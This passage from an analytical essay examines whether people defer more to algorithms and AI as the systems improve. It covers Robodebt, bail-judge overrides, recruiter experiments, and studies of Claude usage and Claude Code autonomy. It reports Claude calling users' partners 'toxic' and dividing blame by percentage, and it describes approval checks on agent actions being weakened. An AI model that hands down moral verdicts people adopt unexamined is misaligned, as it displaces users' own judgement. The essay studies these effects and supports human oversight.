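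In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contract and its duty of good faith, and he excused them from first completing Medicare's slow appeals process. He did not rule on whether the allegations are true. The contract claim rests partly on documents in which UnitedHealth told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court may therefore have to determine whether those physicians made the decisions or only signed them. The most useful evidence would be how often staff departed from the predicted date, and what happened to them when they did.

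### Robodebt

A public inquiry has examined Australia's Robodebt scheme. Centrelink, the agency that pays welfare benefits, wanted to recover money from people who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but tax office records often gave only a yearly total. From 2015 the government had a computer divide that total by 26 and treat the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

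Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Her yearly income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rule), she appears to have received $450 too much in each of the 13 fortnights. The computer would calculate a debt of $5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

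Officials had long used mismatches with tax records as leads. Before raising a debt, they usually checked the mismatch, for instance by asking an employer for payslips, and they completed about 20,000 such reviews a year. Under Robodebt, the agency was soon sending about 20,000 letters a week asking recipients to explain mismatches, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the evidence, the system used the average. The government had passed the job of checking to recipients, and many people paid because that was easier than disputing the debt.

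Objecting was also hard inside the government, which had already counted on large savings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not include this warning. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't change the scheme or appeal these decisions, though an appeal might have produced a binding ruling.

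The Australian government conceded in court in November 2019 that a Robodebt debt based on income averaging was unlawful. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. The Commission's witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

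The computer didn't learn, and its designers could have predicted each wrong debt from the formula, so Matthias's responsibility gap can't explain this case. For four years it was still unclear who was responsible, because ministers relied on departments, departments relied on the absence of a court ruling, and front-line staff relied on the computer. The inquiry then named ministers and senior officials and, in a sealed chapter, referred some people for further investigation, as those who hold designers and managers answerable would hope. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. By then most of the victims had got their money back, after years of believing that they might be in the wrong.

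The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a more sophisticated system. According to Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam magazine, the tax authority began using a self-learning algorithm in 2013 to pick out parents who might be committing fraud, and it treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell into poverty, and more than a thousand children went into foster care. The algorithm was only partly to blame. It influenced whom officials investigated, but officials and courts had read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork error. That inflexible reading prevented anyone from considering whether the punishment made sense, and the Netherlands' highest administrative court abandoned it only in 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

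Robodebt is the harder case for the argument that growing capability displaces human judgement. Its central calculation was a division by 26, simple enough for a pocket calculator, and officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before 2015. The government removed their judgement because checking was slow and expensive, even though the computer was no better at the job. Displacement therefore doesn't require a capable system. A better system might have flagged that a woman with no job can't have earned $1,000 a fortnight, but the department already employed people who could notice that. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers that the scheme was raising debts people didn't owe, but it continued for more than two years.

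## Whether deference grows as AI systems improve

Australia's government took decisions away from its officials using a system that could do little more than simple arithmetic, so displacement does not require a capable system. Premise 4 of the displacement argument holds that people defer more to AI systems as the systems improve. This sounds obvious, since most people would rather follow a good adviser than a bad one. But it is hard to test, because AI systems became cheaper, more fluent and more familiar as they became more accurate.

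### What would count as evidence

The ideal study would follow the same people making the same kind of decision for several years while their tool improved. It would also vary the tool's accuracy separately from its price, its fluency and how long people had used it. Without that separation, a judge who accepts more recommendations than she did three years ago may have got used to the tool rather than responded to its greater accuracy. Researchers have rarely run studies like this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, finds that they usually look at one-off interactions and have seldom studied what happens as systems and users change.

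Even a long study could mislead if it only counted how often people agree with the tool, because agreement can rise as the tool improves without anyone deferring to it. Suppose a caseworker makes yes-or-no decisions before seeing the tool's recommendations, and is right 80% of the time. If the tool is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 65% of cases (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). With a better tool that is right 95% of the time, they will agree in 77%.

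People can also come to think more highly of AI as they get used to it, which can look like a response to better technology. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people saw a chatbot as more competent and useful over several sessions, whichever version they used. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and found that the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale, then levelled off at 4.9. The waves had only 21, 36 and 23 respondents, and the survey measured what they thought of AI, not whether they deferred to it.

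### Recruiters with better and worse tools

An experiment can isolate the effect of a tool's accuracy by randomly assigning people tools of different quality. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua did this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applicants for a software job purely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a right answer. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had AI recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or always, and they knew which. They also practised on eight applications with the AI, learning after each one whether they had decided correctly.

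The better the AI, the more often recruiters followed it. Those with the 75% version also spent longer on each application than those with the 85% version. Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter can always get the right answer by studying an application, at a cost of C, where a correct decision is worth 1. The AI's signal tells her how likely the applicant is to be good. If that probability is below C or above 1 − C, studying costs more than the risk of a mistake, so she follows the AI. A more accurate AI leaves her in doubt less often. If C is 0.1 and half the applicants are good, the model's formulas give these results:

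| How often the AI alone is right | How often the recruiter studies the application | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 88% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 94% | 20% | 1.1% |

Replacing the 75%-accurate AI with the 88%-accurate one makes decisions worse, because the mistakes the recruiter stops catching outnumber the ones the AI stops making. Beyond 88%, decisions improve because the AI's gains in accuracy more than make up for the additional mistakes she misses, until a perfect AI would leave her none to catch.

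In the experiment, recruiters with the 75% AI made better decisions on average than those with the 85% AI. But the difference was statistically significant only on a scale that gave extra credit for being confident and right, not when Dell'Acqua counted correct decisions. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", which fairly describes how the recruiters behaved but is too strong for their accuracy.

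Still, this is the cleanest evidence for premise 4, since the tools differed only in quality. But the task had right answers, and the recruiters knew how good their tool was. When people took advice on everyday moral dilemmas, an adviser's poor performance a few minutes earlier made no detectable difference to its influence. Nobody could check whether its answers were right, so people may have had to judge the advice by how it looked. Research described in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found something similar for factual questions: users noticed whether a model's responses were consistent more than whether they were correct. More capable systems may therefore attract more moral deference only if they also seem more capable, and a fluent but mediocre system could attract just as much.

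A better system can also make deference less harmful without making it more common. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates how often a person would rely on a wrong answer that a model had stated with certainty, at nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for a small Llama model. The estimate multiplies how often a model is confidently wrong by how often people believe confident answers, so the stronger model's figure can be lower just because it makes fewer confident mistakes.

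### What people ask Claude to decide

Outside the laboratory, some people do hand moral questions to chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, a small language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings matched to within one level.

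The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The second category comes closest to measuring moral deference. A conversation counted as moderate if the user regularly relied on Claude to say what was right or wrong, and as severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgement, for instance by trusting nobody else's ethical guidance.

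Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. Severe cases involving value judgements or actions each made up between 0.01% and 0.1%. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have at least 10,000 a day in which somebody systematically handed over moral judgement.

Moderate and severe cases of all kinds were most common in conversations about personal topics. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture or on health, and less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use. In the conversations about values, users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and in some disputes divided the blame by percentage, and users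 rarely pushed back.

Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and said they regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Sharma and colleagues found no such signs of harm from value judgements in the December conversations. That isn't very reassuring, because someone who has adopted a chatbot's view of her husband may see no reason to complain about it.

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of moderate or severe cases rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, shortly before June. Premise 4 would predict a rise after such a release, but this one took several months, and a direct response to the new models should have come quickly.

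Better models might also have produced the trend without anyone becoming more deferential. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations involve a user handing over a decision, and 500 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, the total falls to 750, and the share of those 20 conversations rises from 2% to 2.7%. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that users may have become more willing to disclose personal troubles, or that more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. A shift towards personal topics can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those topics. But the study didn't follow individual users, so it can't show that anyone came to defer more.

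Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, but much less often than average when the transcript showed that the user had come to regret an action or a judgement. Companies train models partly on what people prefer, so future models could learn to give verdicts. The researchers tested one of the preference models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much. Training could therefore reinforce deference, but this study doesn't show that it does.

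### Coding agents that act without approval

Usage data from programmers provide better evidence of how reliance changes with experience. By default, Anthropic's agent Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

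The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for problems, so they were supervising differently and not simply deferring more. Some of the difference may also be a selection effect, since people who never trusted the agent probably didn't use it 750 times.

Anthropic also looked at the very longest stretches of work that the agent did without stopping. Between October 2025 and January 2026 these grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, from which Anthropic concludes that capability wasn't the only cause. Users may have gained trust or attempted bigger projects, and the product itself was improving. (The figure then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled.)

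People may check a system's requests less carefully as they review more of them, even when the system stays the same. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agent asked 1,053 paid testers to approve a clearly dangerous command during a session. Only 13.6% refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users approve 97% of the agent's requests, which are mostly for harmless commands, but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

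In August 2026, that automated check became the default for many customers. A company can therefore remove human review from millions of decisions by changing a setting, whatever its users think of the system. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy, which need not follow from its capability.

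Users still control much of what the agent is for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, reports that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. That division would be less reassuring in moral matters, because a choice of method can determine whose interests count, as it did when the cooperative's analysts let an agent choose how to weight the farms.

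Premise 4 therefore has good support for tasks where people can see how accurate a tool is, and very little for moral questions. Habit, repetition and default settings also increase reliance, and would do so even if AI stopped improving.

### Losing the skill to disagree

People may also defer more over time because they become less able to manage without AI. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied this idea to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she holds that good character depends on practised skill. People learn to be fair or compassionate by repeatedly facing situations that call for it, until they notice what matters without being told. If machines take over those situations, people lose the practice. A son who leaves his father's care to a robot, for example, has fewer chances to learn patience. Vallor sees this decline as a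 danger but not as inevitable, because she thinks technology could also improve moral skills if people designed it to.

Dell'Acqua's model shows how a loss of skill could increase deference. A recruiter who is out of practice takes longer to study an application, so C rises. With the AI that is right 75% of the time, raising C from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the share of applications on which she simply follows it, from 20% to 40%, even though the AI has not improved. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) models skill as something that depends on effort, so if she makes less effort this year, she is likely to have less skill next year, and C rises again.

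The best-measured example comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards. That is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

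If the drop is real, it is large enough to matter to patients, and it happened quickly. But the study was not randomized, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, interprets that study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI.

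There seems to be no measurement of this kind for moral skill. Of the 584 empirical papers collected in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026), only 21 were about AI. These dealt mainly with topics such as critical thinking and creativity, and relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. Self-reports are especially weak evidence here, because a judge who no longer notices what makes a case difficult will probably report that her cases are easy. Studies that follow people over time don't fill the gap either, because according to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), they examine whether users rely on AI appropriately, not whether users could still reason without it.

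Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Their remedies include rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue, and making the software pause at important moments so that people have to think.

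It isn't clear how far this deskilling extends to moral judgement. Doctors look for adenomas only at work, whereas people make moral judgements every day with their children, friends and colleagues, and judges who use a bail algorithm still get that practice. But few people have to weigh a stranger's liberty against the public's safety in everyday life. If deskilling does affect judges, it will probably affect specialised judgements like this before everyday ones.

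### Institutions that can't afford to wait

An institution may hand over its decisions to an algorithm even if everyone in it would prefer to keep them. One lender might have a loan officer read each application and consider whether a struggling family deserves another chance, which takes two days and costs $60. A competitor might use an algorithm that answers in a minute for $1. If borrowers prefer quick and cheap loans, the first lender has to copy its competitor or lose its customers, even if its own decisions are fairer.

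Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions that keep slower and more expensive humans will lose out to those that don't, and those that remain will have less reason to respond to what people want. Changes in one area make resistance harder in another. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from its citizens. On their account, all of this can happen even if no AI rebels and nobody thinks AI has better moral judgement.

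Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest an earlier stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI. If teams work faster by handing their value judgements to AI, they could win even when their work no longer reflects what their human members care about. Some individuals already seem to feel this pressure. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI, said, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind".

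A common reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that people would also have capable AI on their side. If those systems were trustworthy, they could warn citizens that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. The strength of this reply depends on who controls the systems and whether people act on the warnings, since people who know they are in a competitive race may still be unable to leave it safely.

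Competition can also favour human judgement. Customers told Dietvorst and Bartels that they would be more inclined to leave an insurer that let an algorithm make moral decisions, so some companies might advertise that people make these decisions. If lawmakers require every lender to provide human review, no lender loses business by providing it, at least until foreign lenders enter the market. Many decisions also aren't subject to competition, since a defendant, for example, can't take her case to a faster court. Courts and welfare offices still have budgets, though, and the agency that introduced Robodebt to save money had no rivals.

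So the competition argument is more convincing for lending, hiring and insurance than for criminal justice. It also supports a slightly different claim from premise 4. Competition removes people from more decisions, and the cause is at least as likely to be a system's speed and price as the quality of its judgement.

### Systems that ask and failures that people notice

A more capable system might return some decisions to people. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic reports that it most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. A bail system that did the same could report that the defendant's mother depends on her and ask the judge how much that should matter. This works only if the system identifies the question as open instead of assuming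 that the mother is irrelevant.

Explanations are less promising. The studies summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* found that explaining an answer can make people rely on it more, while expressing uncertainty can make them rely on it less. But people need to rely on good advice and reject bad advice. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, presented with different amounts of detail and explanation. By the paper's figures, they overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice. Richer displays changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them tell which advice to follow.

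Failures can also make people more careful. A participant in *Looks Fine to Me* found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it". *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that a few visible errors can reduce people's trust more than the errors justify, even when the algorithm still performs better than they do. Well-publicised scandals might have the same effect on a whole profession. But trust in chatbots may not work this way. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) questions the standard view that people trust a machine more each time it succeeds and less each time it fails, and points out that little research has observed trust in everyday chatbot use.

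Improvement weakens this check too, because a better system gives its users fewer failures to learn from. Moral failures are also harder to notice than an invented article, so a court could follow bad moral recommendations for years without anything prompting its judges to check them.

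## When a human should override an algorithm

A judge who notices something wrong with a recommendation has to decide whether to follow it. Premise 5 of the displacement argument implies that she should once the algorithm is better than she is. Whether that is right is partly a question of accuracy, and psychologists were collecting evidence on it long before courts used computers.

### The professor's broken leg

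In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways to predict what somebody will do. A clinician can interview the person, read the file and form an opinion, or a clerk can put a few recorded facts into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies comparing the two, on questions such as who would break parole, and the formula did at least as well in all but one. Later research had similar results. Meehl wrote in his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

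Meehl also described a case in which any sensible person would overrule the formula. A sociologist has an equation that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then learns from the family doctor that the professor has just broken his leg. The equation doesn't account for broken legs, so the sociologist should ignore its result and predict that the professor will stay at home.

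Yet Meehl advised clinicians to make such exceptions very seldom. A broken leg is easy to verify, and it almost settles what the person will do. Most reasons clinicians give for departing from a formula are harder to verify and less decisive. A parole officer may think a prisoner is truly sorry, but she can't easily check, and she probably doesn't know how often such prisoners reoffend. She can also find something special about nearly any prisoner if she looks. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians who were free to make exceptions made too many, and overrode more correct predictions than wrong ones.

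Some psychologists rejected the statistical approach altogether. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because his life has its own causes. Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that a person who had to play Russian roulette once would still choose the gun with one bullet over the gun with five. That seems right, but it only applies when people know nothing else about the case, and the doctor did know something else.

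### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an algorithm answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 850 right. A human then reverses some of its answers. Each reversal either fixes an error or makes a right answer wrong, so the final accuracy depends on which answers the human reverses.

| Answers the human reverses | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 85% |
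| 100 picked at random | 15 | 85 | 78% |
| 100, of which 60 were errors | 60 | 40 | 87% |
| 230 picked on a weak hunch | 60 | 170 | 74% |

If wrongly overriding the algorithm does as much harm as wrongly following it, overriding helps only in cases where the algorithm is wrong more than half the time. That standard is hard to meet when the algorithm is wrong in only 15% of cases overall.

The last row shows how a hunch can contain real information and still do harm. Suppose the human gets a bad feeling about 40% of the algorithm's errors and 20% of its right answers. The feeling is twice as common when something is wrong, but because there are many more right answers than errors, it occurs on 170 right answers and only 60 errors. Overriding in response to a warning sign reduces errors only if the sign is more than 850/150, or about 5.7, times as common among errors as among right answers.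 If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to 19.

Premise 5 is partly right, because a reason that justified overriding a mediocre algorithm may not justify overriding a good one. But as long as the algorithm makes any mistakes, strong enough evidence can justify an override. For example, a doctor's report that someone has a broken leg would justify overriding either algorithm's prediction that they will go to the cinema, because broken legs are rare among people who go.

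Unequal costs move the halfway point. Let *q* be the probability that the recommendation is wrong, G the gain from fixing an error and L the loss from spoiling a right answer. An override pays when

qG > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L/(G + L).

A judge who thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention needs to be more than 80% sure that the algorithm is wrong before she releases someone it would detain. She needs to be only 20% sure before she detains someone it would release.

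That second figure doesn't justify jailing people on a slight suspicion if the county has already set its decision threshold by the same four-to-one ratio. Everyone the algorithm recommends releasing then has an estimated risk below 20%, and she needs new evidence to raise that estimate. If the county used a different ratio, she may want to override the recommendation without doubting the forecast. She then disagrees with the county's values, and the count of errors can't resolve that disagreement.

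### How overrides turn out

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, judges there could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so it is unusually clear what a correct decision would be. The judges overrode the city's risk tool in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

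Lenient judges will see more missed court dates than strict ones even if they predict equally well, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of her defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. They couldn't observe all of these outcomes, because a defendant in jail can't miss court. They estimated the missing ones using the fact that cases were assigned to judges almost at random, and some judges released almost everyone in a given range of scores.

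On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin. The 10% who did better than the algorithm had about as much experience as their colleagues and similar politics, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

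Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used the rest of the file. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. So some judges do recognise broken legs, the unusual facts that justify overriding the algorithm, while most of the others apparently override it because of facts that don't justify doing so.

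Earlier research on bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. *Man and Machine* describes their finding that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%, and paid too much attention to the current charge. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. Such a model reproduces what judges do consistently, without much of the variation that comes from their mood or the last case they heard.

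Premise 5 applies only "once the algorithm is better", and some tools now in use may not meet that condition. *Man and Machine* also reports that in the Dane County trial, the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations misclassified defendants more often than the judge did without help. The tool recommended cash bail too often. A review of six pretrial tools, including this one, found that when comparing a defendant who later got into trouble with one who didn't, the tools ranked the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

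What the judges knew might also explain the difference between the two places. In Dane County, the prosecutor and defence lawyer argued in front of the judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally made up their minds from a printed report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

Studies of hiring have found similar results to those from the mid-Atlantic city. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned only whether an applicant was in the highest, middle or lowest group, and could still hire anyone. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often hired against its recommendations made worse hires on average, even when their applicants were similar. "Worse" mainly means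 that the workers left sooner, and a manager might have wanted something other than a long stay.

### When people and machines do better together

Overriding is only one way for people to work with a machine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

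The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

In one laboratory's experiments, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people with the AI's advice were right 69% of the time. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. If so, more capable AI makes good overrides rarer, because there are fewer errors to correct and people are less able to recognise them.

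The experiments may understate how well people could do, because participants seldom had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same research. The typical study had a single session of about 30 decisions and gave participants no feedback on which ones they had got right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included this feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the person and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short of it by 0.31.

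The positive figure is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48), and no study in the collection had varied feedback experimentally. The idea is still plausible, and it would put bail judges at a disadvantage. A judge who wrongly jails someone never finds out, because the defendant has no chance to prove her wrong. She does hear about the releases that went badly, which may explain why one violent case can make her jail people who pose little risk.

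People can also fail to notice the cases that most need their attention. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate.

### Sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

Researchers have therefore tried to take the choice of cases away from the human. In *learning to defer*, a computer system decides which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who wanted to make the joint decisions of people and machines more accurate and fairer. It also cites later work by Mozannar and Sontag that turned the idea into a formal training problem.

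The basic rule is simple. For each case, the system estimates the probability that its own best answer is right and the probability that the person's answer would be right, and gives the case to whichever is higher. Suppose, to continue with the invented algorithm, that 800 of the 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are unusual:

| | Algorithm right | Human right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 routine cases | 740 | 640 | Algorithm |
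| 200 unusual cases | 110 | 150 | Human |
| All 1,000 cases | 850 | 790 | Send each type to the better of the two: 890 |

The human is less accurate than the algorithm overall, but having her decide the unusual cases raises accuracy from 85% to 89%. An institution that compared only their overall accuracy would have removed her.

According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), a person can beat a model that has learned everything its data can teach because she may have information the model lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. But the system that assigns cases to the model or to a person lacks that information too. It can learn to send doctors all patients with a certain history because doctors often know something useful about them, but it can't learn that a particular professor broke his leg this afternoon. Somebody therefore still needs the power to step in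 when the system hasn't referred a case to a person.

A cruder version hands a case to an expert whenever the algorithm is unsure. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that simple rules of this kind can fail if the experts are specialised or the cases change over time. A heart specialist, for example, may not be able to help when the algorithm is unsure about a rash. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a rule that also accounts for the expert's fee, consulting one only when the expected improvement exceeds it. The expert may be another model, so the method doesn't guarantee people a role. People's abilities also change, particularly if they get out of practice, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) belongs to a new line of work on that problem.

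These methods address the accuracy part of premise 5 fairly well. They show that an algorithm can be more accurate than a human on average but not for a recognisable group of cases. But a designer can train such a system only on examples that someone has already labelled with the right answers. If people dispute what the right answer is, the system will send the case to whoever agrees with its labels.

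### Overrides that aren't about accuracy

*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models overriding in a setting where this kind of dispute arises. In the model, a caseworker assigns housing to homeless families. The rule gives each place to the most vulnerable family, but sometimes a less vulnerable family would benefit more. The caseworker can depart from the rule only a limited number of times, because places are few and managers are watching.

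The best policy is to use an override when the gain exceeds the value of keeping it for later. Suppose a caseworker has one override left and two decisions to make. At each decision there is a 50% chance that overriding would achieve nothing, a 25% chance of a gain of 2 and a 25% chance of a gain of 10. Keeping the override for the last decision is worth 3 on average (0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10), so she should use it on the first decision for a gain of 10 but not for a gain of 2. If most gains are modest and a few are enormous, as when a place saves a family from immediate danger, she should pass up many of the modest ones, even if she always judges the gain correctly. This is a separate reason to follow Meehl's advice.

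Records from St. Louis suggest that caseworkers respond to scarcity, since their overrides shifted towards whichever kind of housing had recently had vacancies. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Families' needs probably aren't greatest on Mondays, but Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing.

The caseworker in this model thinks the place should go to somebody other than the most vulnerable family, even if the rule has identified that family correctly. More accurate measures of vulnerability wouldn't change her mind, so her override needs a different kind of justification from the sociologist's.

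### Four grounds for an override

A person who overrides an algorithm might claim that it lacks a relevant fact, that it was built to predict the wrong outcome, that following it would violate someone's rights, or that nobody with the authority to decide the matter has decided it this way. Accuracy data can test only the first of these claims, because accuracy is measured against the outcome the algorithm was built to predict.

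The woman arrested for theft has a missed court date on her record from two years ago. If a hospital letter proves that she was having an emergency operation that morning, the judge knows a *missing fact*, because the Public Safety Assessment counts the missed date but not the reason for it. A court could check whether such letters matter by finding past defendants who had them and counting how many returned to court. If they returned as reliably as people who had never missed a date, the judge was right to discount the missed date. The designers could then add medical reasons to the tool, and later judges wouldn't need to override it for this reason. More data and better models steadily reduce the need for such overrides, though new kinds of missing facts will keep appearing.

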